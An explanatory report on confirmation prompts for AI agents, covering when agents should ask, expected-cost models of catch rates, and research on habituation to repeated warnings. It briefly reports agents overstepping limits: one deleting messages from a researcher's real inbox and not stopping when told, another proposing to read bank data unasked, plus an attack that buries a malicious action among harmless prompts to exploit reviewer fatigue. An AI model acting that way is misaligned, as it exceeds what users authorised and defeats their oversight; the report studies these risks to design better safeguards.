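# Confirmation Prompts for AI Agents: When to Ask, and How Repeated Asking Affects Error-Catching

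## What a confirmation prompt is and three rules for when to show one

A confirmation prompt is a pause in which a person must allow or deny an action that an AI agent proposes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a system that combines a large language model with other software so that it can call and run external tools. Such a system can delete a folder or move money, and confirmation prompts are one of the most common safeguards against mistakes when it does. Some designers show a prompt before every action, others only when a mistake would be serious, and others only when the agent is unsure. Each prompt interrupts someone, but leaving one out may let a mistake through, and people who see too many may stop reading them.

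### From tool call to prompt

Suppose the owner of a small shop has an assistant that can edit files, send email and make payments. She asks it to update her invoices folder, send the quarterly statement to her accountant and pay the printer. The language model inside the assistant only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool, such as "send email", and gives the details, such as the recipient, subject and attachment. The application reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. A job like this can easily take dozens of calls.

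A confirmation prompt appears after an agent requests a tool call and before the call runs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and forwards each call, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides. The program works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, whose documentation recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

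Telling an agent to ask first is much weaker than having software outside the model hold its calls until the user approves them. Yan describes a safety researcher who had only the instruction: she told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Suppose the shop owner's assistant asks for her approval before paying the printer $1,840. She may catch an error, such as a wrong amount or account number. Even if she finds nothing wrong, she may want the payment to require her consent. Yan gives the example of an airport ride that the task plainly requires, but that a user may want to approve before the agent spends the money. The shop owner's click also records who was responsible. Such a record matters a good deal for the loan-assessment agent that Huang and Zhou (2026) sketch in *A Two-Dimensional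 Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, where a bank officer makes the final decision and a log documents the process for regulators.

An unread prompt can still serve consent and record-keeping, at least formally, because the user still clicks it. To catch an error, someone has to read the prompt and notice what is wrong. From here on, the main measure of a prompt is therefore how well it helps people catch errors.

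### Four outcomes, and why the approval rate hides them

The user should deny harmful actions and approve good ones, so there are four possible outcomes: harmful action denied, harmful action approved, good action approved, and good action denied. "Harmful" includes overreach, which is any action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Overreach can look helpful, as when the agent in Yan's study proposed to read the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget, which nobody had asked it to do.

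The catch rate is the share of harmful actions shown to a person that the person denies. The approval rate is the share of all prompts that the person approves. Companies can calculate the approval rate from their logs, but to calculate the catch rate, someone has to know which actions were harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at 97%. Either an excellent reviewer or a useless one could produce that rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. A reviewer who makes no mistakes and one who denies 3% of prompts at random would both approve 97%, but the first would catch all 30 harmful actions and the second would catch about one.

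| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions denied | 30 | 1 |
| Harmful actions approved | 0 | 29 |
| Good actions approved | 970 | 941 |
| Good actions denied | 0 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |

Real reviewers fall somewhere between the two. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions. Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions and 110 of 120 legitimate ones, so their catch rate was 45% and their overall approval rate was 73%. Harmful actions are much rarer in ordinary use. If only one action in a hundred were harmful and the volunteers behaved the same way, their approval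 rate would rise to about 91%, and they would still miss more than half of the harmful actions.

A person who denies every action has a catch rate of 100%, so Hossain and colleagues report unsafe approvals and legitimate approvals side by side. Psychologists handle the same problem with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems. Denying a harmful action is a hit, approving a harmful action is a miss, and denying a good action is a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores accept-or-reject decisions in this way, though the reviewers it studies are language models.

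Two quantities describe a reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It measures how well the reviewer tells harmful actions from good ones. The criterion, c, is −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and it measures how strong a case the reviewer needs before saying no. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval. The volunteers with the conventional prompt had a hit rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about 0.75. If the catch rate falls over repeated prompts, people may have stopped looking, which lowers d′, or they may still see the difference but have become readier to say yes, which raises c.

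### Three rules applied to six actions

In the shop example, the assistant proposes the six actions below. The hypothetical percentages are the assistant's own estimates of how likely each action is to be right, and the threshold for asking is 90%.

| Proposed action | If it is wrong | Agent's estimate | Uniform | Stakes-graded | Confidence-graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the invoices folder | Little or no harm | 99% | Ask | Run | Run |
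| Correct a total in a spreadsheet that keeps old versions | Restore the old version | 96% | Ask | Run | Run |
| File a receipt under "travel" | Move it back | 65% | Ask | Run | Ask |
| Email the statement to the accountant | Nobody can recall it | 97% | Ask | Ask | Run |
| Permanently delete a folder of apparent duplicates | The files are gone | 70% | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Pay the printer $1,840 | Money is hard to recover | 98% | Ask | Ask | Run |

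*Uniform prompting* means asking before every action, or every action of a broad type, whatever its stakes or the agent's confidence. Under this rule, the owner sees six prompts. A common variant leaves out actions that only read, so the assistant would open the folder without asking, but the other prompts would stay. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product's earlier default was to ask for approval of every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

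*Stakes-graded prompting* means asking only, or more insistently, when a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to undo. Huang and Zhou describe a typical version, which they call an approval gate. Deny rules block some actions outright, allow rules let low-risk actions run, and a person decides on the rest. Actions are sorted by whether someone can reverse them and how much damage they would do if wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier for medium-risk actions, where the agent notifies the user instead of asking, and the user has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel.

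*Confidence-graded prompting* means asking only when the agent's estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold. The owner sees two prompts, one of them about a receipt she could refile in seconds, but the payment goes out without her seeing it. If the printer's invoice is forged and the agent hasn't noticed, its 98% estimate is badly wrong, and she isn't asked to check. The rule also requires a way to estimate confidence. Yan's program does this only for labeling tools. A language model labels each tool by its consequences (spending, sending, deleting and so on), and any label with a confidence below 0.6 results in a prompt. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below that threshold. This kind of score covers what sort of action a tool performs, which is easier to estimate than whether the user wants the action.

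This report uses "graded" for the prompting rules and "calibration" for probabilities, where it means agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a well-calibrated agent attaches 90% confidence to each of a hundred actions, about ninety of them should turn out to be right. Many writers would also call the stakes rule "calibrated". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), for example, proposes designs that calibrate human involvement to risk. But confidence-graded prompting depends on how well the agent's probabilities are calibrated, so using the same word for the rules would be confusing.

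A common measure of the accuracy of stated probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. Perfect predictions score 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score also depends on how well a person tells good cases from bad, so it does not measure calibration alone. Hossain and colleagues used it to score their human reviewers' stated confidence in each decision. Reviewers with the conventional prompt scored 0.210, not far from the score for always saying 50%.

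### How current products ask

Wang and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as it stood in April 2026 and found that 15 pause during a task to ask a person for approval. The great majority of these prompts concern a single command or tool call. For example, Manus, a general-purpose agent, asks about terminal commands, and ChatGPT's custom actions ask about calls to outside services. Some products ask about larger pieces of work. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan at the start and the finished code changes at the end. Claude Code shows a proposed file edit as a marked-up comparison of old and new text. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Google's Gemini CLI can also ask for a wider permission, such as leaving the sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer that limits the damage the agent can do.

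Products differ more in when they ask than in what they ask about. In April, Claude Code's default mode and Gemini CLI's restricted mode asked before every action, which is uniform prompting. Cursor, a code editor, asks when it rates an action as high-risk. Other systems use a simpler check as a proxy for the stakes. Claude Code keeps a list of dangerous command patterns, and GitHub Copilot's agent mode asks only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. GitHub's Copilot CLI lets users write their own lists of tools to allow or deny. Wang and colleagues name only one production example of confidence-graded prompting, Microsoft Agent Framework, in which an agent can refer a decision to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. A product may offer several triggers as settings. OpenAI lists three approval policies for Codex: ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask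 only at the sandbox boundary, or never ask.

The simplest prompts let the user only allow or deny an action. Most systems also offer "always allow", which covers the same action for the rest of the session or permanently. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit the action before approving it, and Devin and Microsoft's framework accept comments. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes an option in Claude Code's shell-command prompts that approves the command and switches the session to automatic review, which eliminates most later prompts.

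Users' answers to confirmation prompts are hard to interpret afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of another 115. It found that people weigh the scope and risk of an action, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent, and the environment it runs in. The same command may deserve a different answer if any of these changes, which is a reason to be wary of "always allow". The paper adds that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A denial is ambiguous too, since the user may object to one command or to the agent's whole approach.

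A product's behavior can also differ from what its settings suggest. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot still created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without a permission step, and the researchers found no way to require one. OpenAI says this mode asks users to confirm high-impact actions, but opening a mailbox may not count as one.

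Claude Code's default has changed since April. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can still choose Manual mode, which prompts them before most edits, shell commands and network requests. Codex has a comparable option, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as a separate agent that reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Michael and Roesner found it switched off by default.

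## When a prompt is worth its cost

Every prompt takes some of the user's attention, and it prevents a loss only if the agent was about to make a mistake and the user catches it. So whether to ask depends on four quantities: *e*, the chance that the action is wrong; *L*, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead; *q*, the catch rate; and *c*, the attention the prompt takes.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is e × L. If it asks, the user always pays c, and a wrong action still gets through with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is c + e × (1 − q) × L. Asking is cheaper when

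c + e × (1 − q) × L < e × L

which simplifies to

e × L × q > c.

The left side is the average loss that a prompt prevents. In the shop owner's case, the assistant is 98% sure of the $1,840 payment to the printer. If its estimate is right and a mistake would lose the whole sum, the expected loss is 2% of $1,840, or $36.80. If she catches 45% of bad actions, like the volunteers who saw the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, the prompt saves her $16.56 on average. If it takes a minute to read and her time is worth $30 an hour, it costs her 50 cents, so the assistant should ask.

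The agent's choice to file the receipt under "travel" is much more likely to be wrong, at 35%. But if the user could move it back in half a minute, a mistake would cost only 25 cents, and the expected loss is about 9 cents. A 50-cent prompt isn't worth it, even if she catches every error.

Some versions of the rule leave out q. For example, *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) in effect assumes that the person always corrects the agent's mistakes, so q equals 1. That is optimistic for confirmation prompts.

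### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of weighing an interruption against its expected benefit is much older than language-model agents. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research describes LookOut, an assistant for the email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. It could then do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment without asking.

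Horvitz starts with only two options, acting and not acting. The user either wants the service or doesn't, so there are four outcomes, and each has a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted).

The formula for doing nothing has the same form. Plotted against p, each option is a straight line, and the program should act when p is above the point where the two lines cross. Asking adds a third line. Asking about an unwanted action usually annoys the user less than taking it, but asking about a wanted action is usually worse than just taking it. The best choice is therefore to do nothing when p is low, ask when it is in the middle, and act when it is high.

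For example, suppose the right choice between acting and holding back is worth 1, the wrong choice 0, and asking 0.8 in either case. The program should do nothing if the probability that acting is right is below 20%, act if it is above 80%, and ask in between. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.7, the program should ask only between 30% and 70%.

Horvitz also describes how the thresholds should change with the user's attention. Someone deep in another task minds an unwanted calendar window more, so LookOut should be surer before it opens one. Someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, so the threshold for offering it should be lower. LookOut also waited before offering help, and it waited longer after longer messages, because Horvitz had found that people wanted time to read them first. How much a question disrupts the user therefore depends on when it is asked. The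 paper doesn't model how one question affects the next.

An agent in the middle of a task usually has only two of these options, acting or asking, because the user has already requested the work. Under the rule above, it should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/(L × q). This is Horvitz's upper threshold with an explicit allowance for users who approve the wrong thing.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to questions an agent asks before it has settled on an action. Their agent drafts several questions, predicts how the user might answer each one, and estimates how much the answer would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the expected improvement is larger than c, and otherwise goes ahead without asking. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the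 best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was a confidence threshold, which the researchers had to retune for each task and each value of c. A confirmation prompt is a simple case of their method, with one question, two possible answers and an expected improvement of e × L × q.

### What the three prompting rules leave out

The next example has a hundred actions. All of its numbers are inventions.

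| Actions | Chance wrong (e) | Loss if wrong (L) | Expected loss per action | Expected loss for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 reversible edits | 2% | $5 | $0.10 | $8 |
| 15 outgoing messages | 10% | $40 | $4 | $60 |
| 5 irreversible payments | 2% | $2,000 | $40 | $200 |

Without any prompts, the expected loss is $268. Each prompt costs $0.50. Suppose for now that the user catches 45% of wrong actions, however many prompts there are. A prompt is then worth its cost when e × L is above about $1.11, so the agent should ask about messages and payments but not edits. The total cost would be $161, made up of $10 for 20 prompts and $151 in remaining losses.

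*Confidence-graded prompting* ignores differences in L. The agent is 90% sure of each message and 98% sure of everything else, so with a 95% threshold it asks only about messages. The total is $248.50, barely better than never asking. Changing the threshold doesn't help much because the agent is equally sure of its edits and payments, so any threshold high enough to include the 5 payments also includes the 80 edits. By the rule above, the agent should ask about a $5 edit when its confidence is below about 78%, a $40 message below about 97%, and a $2,000 payment below about 99.94%. Horvitz points out that a threshold picked by hand implies a judgement about costs, even if nobody made it explicitly. With these values of c and q, a single 90% threshold would be right only if every mistake cost about $11.

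*Stakes-graded prompting* ignores differences in e. If the agent asks only about payments, the total is $180.50. That is much better, but the agent misses 15 messages that are worth asking about. Lowering the cutoff to $40 would include them and solve the problem here, because the actions with larger losses also have larger expected losses. It would work less well if e varied between messages. A routine statement and a message to a guessed address might both have $40 at stake, but the statement, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, has an expected loss of 4 cents, while the message, with a 30% chance, has an expected loss of $12.

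*Uniform prompting* ignores both. It costs $197.40 in total, including $40 for edit prompts that prevent only $3.60 of losses. It is still better than asking only about messages, because the user sees the payments.

This example favours the stakes rule because the payments account for three-quarters of the expected loss. A different mix of actions could favour the confidence rule. In the one simulation that *CASEL* (2026) reports, allocating checks by stakes (consequences and reversibility) roughly halved severe side effects compared with ranking actions by uncertainty.

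### When prompts compete for attention

A fixed catch rate is unrealistic. In one Anthropic experiment, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose the catch rate in the example, averaged over all the prompts a user sees, is 60% with 5 prompts, 50% with 15, 45% with 20 and 10% with 100.

| The agent asks about | Prompts | Catch rate | Total cost | Total cost at a fixed 45% |
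|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | $268.00 | $268.00 |
| Everything (uniform) | 100 | 10% | $291.20 | $197.40 |
| Messages (confidence-graded) | 15 | 50% | $245.50 | $248.50 |
| Payments (stakes-graded) | 5 | 60% | $150.50 | $180.50 |
| Messages and payments | 20 | 45% | $161.00 | $161.00 |

Uniform prompting now costs more than never asking, and the best choice changes from prompting for messages and payments to prompting for payments alone. The message prompts still satisfy e × L × q > c. Each prevents $1.80 of losses on average and costs $0.50, so the 15 of them save a net $19.50. But they also lower the catch rate on payments from 60% to 45%, which adds $30 in losses on the $200 at risk there. Adding the message prompts therefore leaves the user $10.50 worse off.

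Each message prompt does $2 of damage to the payment prompts, so its real cost is $2.50. In general, an extra prompt pays only if

e × L × q − c > (the fall in q) × (the expected loss from the actions the agent already asks about).

q is the catch rate after the extra prompt. When there are few other prompts, or none about anything serious, the right side is close to zero and the simple rule works. The rule fails when the same user gets both important and unimportant prompts. If the catch rate depends only on the number of prompts, the agent should rank actions by e × L and ask about the highest-ranked first, stopping when the next prompt isn't worth asking.

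Which actions an agent should ask about depends on how quickly the catch rate falls as prompts increase. If the user caught 50% of wrong actions with 20 prompts, instead of 45%, asking about messages and payments would cost $148 and again be the cheapest option. Few designers know their users' catch rates to within five percentage points. Prompting for edits, however, isn't worthwhile at any catch rate, because an edit has an expected loss of 10 cents and a prompt costs 50 cents.

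Economists call harm that falls on someone else a negative externality. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) applies the term to security prompts because each false alarm or unnecessary interaction uses up attention that users might need for other prompts. Those prompts can come from different software, so a developer who adds a prompt may never see the harm. One remedy the paper discusses is a Pigovian tax, a charge equal to the harm done to others. In the example, the tax on a message prompt would be $2.

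Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue using 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A guard program scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead. The best threshold sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of all dangerous actions went ahead. When fatigue began after 50 reviews instead, the best threshold sent 72%. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so the simulation shows what would happen if people tired this way but isn't evidence that they do.

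An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard asked for confirmation of 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard asked for confirmation of only 26%, the attack's success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a different curve, in which people improve over the first few cases and then get worse. Its system divides image-classification tasks between an AI model and a simulated human expert. Each case the expert handles changes their accuracy on later ones, so the system has to consider the expert's workload so far when assigning each case. If real users also need to warm up, the first few prompts could make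 later ones more useful.

A person who runs several agents has to divide their attention among them. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study a model in which agents can look for missing information themselves or ask a person who answers at most one question at a time. The person always answers correctly and never tires, so the questions compete only for time. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that even then, no ranking computed separately for each agent is optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others waiting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

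### What the model omits

**Good actions wrongly denied.** The rule counts only the mistakes a user catches. Users also turn down actions they would have wanted, and someone then has to redo the work or live without it. If users deny a share f of good actions, and each such denial costs D, a prompt pays only when

e × L × q > c + (1 − e) × f × D.

Volunteers who saw the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study denied about 8% of legitimate actions. If blocking a legitimate message costs $10, these denials add an average of 72 cents to the cost of each message prompt, more than the cost of the user's attention. At a fixed catch rate of 45%, the prompt would still be worth its cost, but its net benefit would fall from $1.30 to 58 cents.

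Asking is justified less often when the helper redoes the work instead of approving it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies an agent that can hand a question to a stronger model. Once the agent has nearly finished its answer, it should hand over the question only if its chance of being right is below the stronger model's reliability minus (cost of asking ÷ L), where L is the loss from a wrong answer. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time, an agent that is 95% sure should keep the question however high the stakes. A confirmation prompt can still be worthwhile when the agent is more reliable than the reviewer, as long as wrong denials do little harm, because an approval leaves the agent's action unchanged.

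**Dependent steps.** The example treats the hundred actions as separate, but an agent's later actions often build on earlier ones. If the shop owner's assistant types the wrong total into a spreadsheet and then pays that amount, a $5 mistake becomes a $2,000 one. An edit with a 2% chance of causing this has an expected loss of $40, the same as a payment. A prompt at the payment might also catch the error, but only if the user can tell that the total is wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, make this criticism of Horvitz's approach, which deals with single decisions. Their model schedules checkpoints across a whole task to limit how much work the agent has to redo after an error.

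In the model, users keep answering however often the agent asks, but many real users switch prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents handling files, 80 of which involved automatically approved actions. Some users had turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

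Switching off every prompt can be sensible. In the example, a user who faces a hundred prompts would save $23.20 by doing so. But she would also lose the five payment prompts, which on their own would have saved her $117.50. If one unnecessary prompt early in the session makes her one percentage point more likely to switch everything off, it costs her about $1.18 on average, more than twice the value of the attention she spends answering it.

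## Habituation and other reasons people stop checking

The calculation in the worked example above didn't depend on why the catch rate fell as prompts piled up, but the right remedy does. Changing the look of a familiar dialog box may bring back the shop owner's attention if she has stopped noticing it, but it probably won't change her mind if she has concluded from 200 harmless prompts that her assistant rarely makes mistakes. People call both of these "approval fatigue", though she may not be tired in either case.

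### What habituation is

Habituation is the weakening of a response caused by repetition of the stimulus. The standard definition, from Rankin and colleagues (2009) and quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. Habituation is a very simple kind of learning. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that closes its leaflets when touched. After enough touches, the leaflets reopen and stay open, even in the rain.

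Gershman lists ten characteristics of habituation, and several matter for prompts. The response recovers, at least partly, after a rest from the stimulus, but it declines faster after several rounds of repetition and rest. The decline is usually quicker when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and a very intense stimulus may produce no decline. A new stimulus that closely resembles the old one gets a weakened response the first time it appears, which psychologists call generalization, and the response is stronger the less the two resemble each other. A strong, unfamiliar stimulus can also restore the response to the old one for a while.

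If the shop owner's prompts follow this pattern, she will read the first one each morning more carefully than the last one of the previous evening. She will lose interest a little sooner each day. She will also skim a payment prompt that looks like the 40 file prompts before it.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) attributes habituation to a mental model that the brain forms when a person first sees a warning. The brain automatically compares later warnings with this model, and if they match, the person relies on the model and looks less at the screen. The paper also distinguishes habituation from habit, which is an automatic action learned because it gets results. Clicking "Allow" could easily become a habit because it gets an agent moving again. Habituation affects attention, before any action, and people are usually unaware of it.

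### Five other explanations

**Tiredness** makes a reviewer worse at everything, so she will read an unfamiliar prompt as badly as a familiar one. She needs a rest from all work, so an hour without prompts won't help if she spends it doing her accounts.

An overloaded reviewer has more to process than she has time for, even if she is fresh and the prompts are new to her. She should catch errors at her usual rate again as soon as the load drops.

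In the **low-prevalence effect**, people who search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage scans, miss a larger share of them than people who search for common ones. Much of the effect seems to occur because people require stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare.

An ideal reviewer would also change her criterion. Suppose denying a good action costs D and approving a harmful one costs L. She should deny an action when what she sees is at least

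(1 − e)/e × D/L

times as likely with a harmful action as with a good one. As harmful actions become rarer, e falls and the bar rises. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.3, like the volunteers who saw the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, and suppose both mistakes cost the same. Under the standard normal model, her best policy catches 74% of harmful actions if half of all actions are harmful, 15% if a tenth are, and 0.2% if one in a hundred is. If approving a harmful action costs 100 times as much as denying a good one, the best catch rate at one in a hundred returns to about 74%, but she also has to deny about a quarter of the good actions. A low catch rate can therefore be the right policy when mistakes are cheap. When they are expensive, it is a real failure.

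**Complacency.** People often check a machine less when it has usually worked. Researchers call this complacency when people check less than the machine's reliability justifies. Complacency is an attitude toward the agent, so it should also affect how carefully the user reviews the finished work.

**Reasonable inference.** Many harmless prompts are evidence that the next one will be harmless too. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the next action is wrong is 1/(n + 2) after n good actions and no bad ones. The shop owner can use this chance as e in the previous section's rule, e × L × q > c. If she catches 45% of errors and each prompt takes 50 cents' worth of attention, reading prompts for messages where a mistake would cost $40 stops being worthwhile after about 34 good ones. Reading prompts for $2,000 payments stays worthwhile until about 1,800.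 Someone who reasons this way should keep reading payment prompts long after she stops reading the rest. Her evidence may be worse than she thinks, though, because she counts any harmful action she approved without noticing as a good one.

These explanations make different predictions about three changes a designer could make.

| Cause | Prompts come further apart | Prompts look different | More of the actions are wrong |
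|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention partly recovers | Attention recovers | Little change, unless an error startles the user |
| Tiredness | Helps only if the user rests in between | No change | Little change |
| Overload | Helps if fewer prompts arrive at busy moments | No change, unless the new design is quicker to read | No change, or worse |
| Low-prevalence effect | No change if the share of errors stays the same | No change | User catches a larger share but denies more good actions |
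| Complacency | Little change | Little change | More checking once the user notices errors |
| Reasonable inference | No change | No change, unless the look signals risk | More checking once the user notices errors, especially where stakes are high |

The line between habituation and inference is less sharp than the table suggests. Gershman models habituation itself as a kind of inference, in which an organism keeps estimating how intense a signal is and responds according to the probability that it exceeds a danger threshold. The strength of the response is

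Φ((x̂ − ψ)/σ),

where x̂ is the estimated intensity, ψ is the threshold, σ is the uncertainty of the estimate, and Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the estimate stays one unit below the threshold. When σ is 1, the response is 16%. Repetition makes the organism more certain, and once σ has shrunk to 0.5 the response is only 2%. If the estimate is above the threshold, repetition strengthens the response.

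In Gershman's model, a habituated user has in a sense learned that prompts are safe. She has learned this from the prompts themselves, whereas someone reasoning about the agent would look at what happened after each click. A designer can still distinguish habituation from reasoning about the agent by changing how the prompts look while keeping the agent's actions the same.

### Repeated warnings in the scanner and in the field

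Most of the direct evidence comes from computer security warnings. In a 2015 experiment by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, participants repeatedly viewed warnings inside a brain scanner. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), describes a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centers at the second showing and further drops after that.

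A single session can't show whether attention recovers, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe each one was. The images included 20 warnings that appeared four times a day and never changed, and 20 ordinary software screens that were new each day. The researchers used the new screens as a baseline because tiredness should have reduced participants' response to them too.

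The average number of fixations (places where the eye pauses) fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition of a warning reduced the count by about a quarter of a fixation. Overnight, the count rose by a little more than a third of a fixation, reversing roughly half of the decline from a day's four showings. Recovery also seemed to weaken during the week in the eye-tracking data. In the scans, attention recovered significantly on most mornings but not on the last.

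People who look at a warning less may still recognise it at a glance and make the right decision. Vance and colleagues tested this with students who used their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students visited an app store that the researchers had secretly built, where they installed and ranked three apps from a list of ten. A permission warning appeared before each installation. The researchers told students to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and used a quiz to check that they knew these rules. The students also believed that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

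The researchers knew which requests were bad, so the refusal rate for these apps measures how often students caught them. Among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, the refusal rate fell from 87% to 55%. In the fitted model, each further warning reduced the odds of refusing by just under 3%. Over the 71 warnings that the average student saw, this lowers the refusal rate from about 89% to about 54%. The odds of refusing were about twice as high after a break of a day or more, although this estimate is imprecise.

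Several of the rival explanations fit this experiment poorly. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so tiredness and overload probably caused little of the decline. Bad requests weren't rare either, since 37% of the warnings contained one.

Reasonable inference is harder to exclude. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that there was no real danger. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect. They address it by comparing these students with 47 others, whose warnings kept changing in appearance. The second group had just as much reason to think there was no danger, but its refusal rate fell only to 76%. If the changes in appearance worked by restoring attention, habituation accounts for at least 21 of the 32 percentage points that the first group lost. The remaining 11 could be due to habituation, inference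 or something else. The researchers analysed only the forbidden requests, so they can't distinguish a fall in sensitivity from a rise in the criterion.

### How habituation spreads to new prompts

The shop owner may get her first payment prompt after weeks of prompts about files. Whether she has already stopped paying attention depends on how far habituation to one kind of prompt carries over to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this with 600 people online. Participants had ten seconds to classify each picture of Batman as a photograph or a cartoon, and believed that wrong answers would reduce their pay. After each picture, they had to dismiss a notification about their performance that looked like a Firefox permission request. A security warning that appeared to be triggered by an outside website replaced one of these notifications. Half of the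 participants saw the warning after the first picture, before any notifications, and the other half saw it after 14 notifications.

Two of the warnings resembled the notification: a website's request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension. About 25% of people accepted the location request when it came first, and about 46% accepted it when it came after 14 notifications. Acceptance of the extension request rose from about 25% to about 39%, though the evidence for this increase was weaker. Two other prompts looked quite different, and participants were no more likely to accept them after the notifications. About 3% agreed to save a program file, whether the prompt came before or after the notifications. About 13% agreed to open a spreadsheet with macros (small programs that can carry malware) when that prompt came first, and about 8% when it came after the notifications.

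To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a yellow duck instead of a warning. People dismissed the duck no faster when it appeared fifteenth than when it appeared first, so they weren't rushing through everything they saw. But they responded to the location request about 1.1 seconds faster when it appeared fifteenth.

The results don't completely separate similar prompts from dissimilar ones. People also responded faster to the save prompt when it came fifteenth (p = 0.02), although Vance and colleagues treat this as no difference. The prompts differed in content as well as looks, and so few people agreed to save the file that a small effect would have been hard to see. The researchers add that participants may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. A warning that resembles the notification has its buttons in nearly the same place, so part of the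 increase in acceptance could come from clicking there out of habit.

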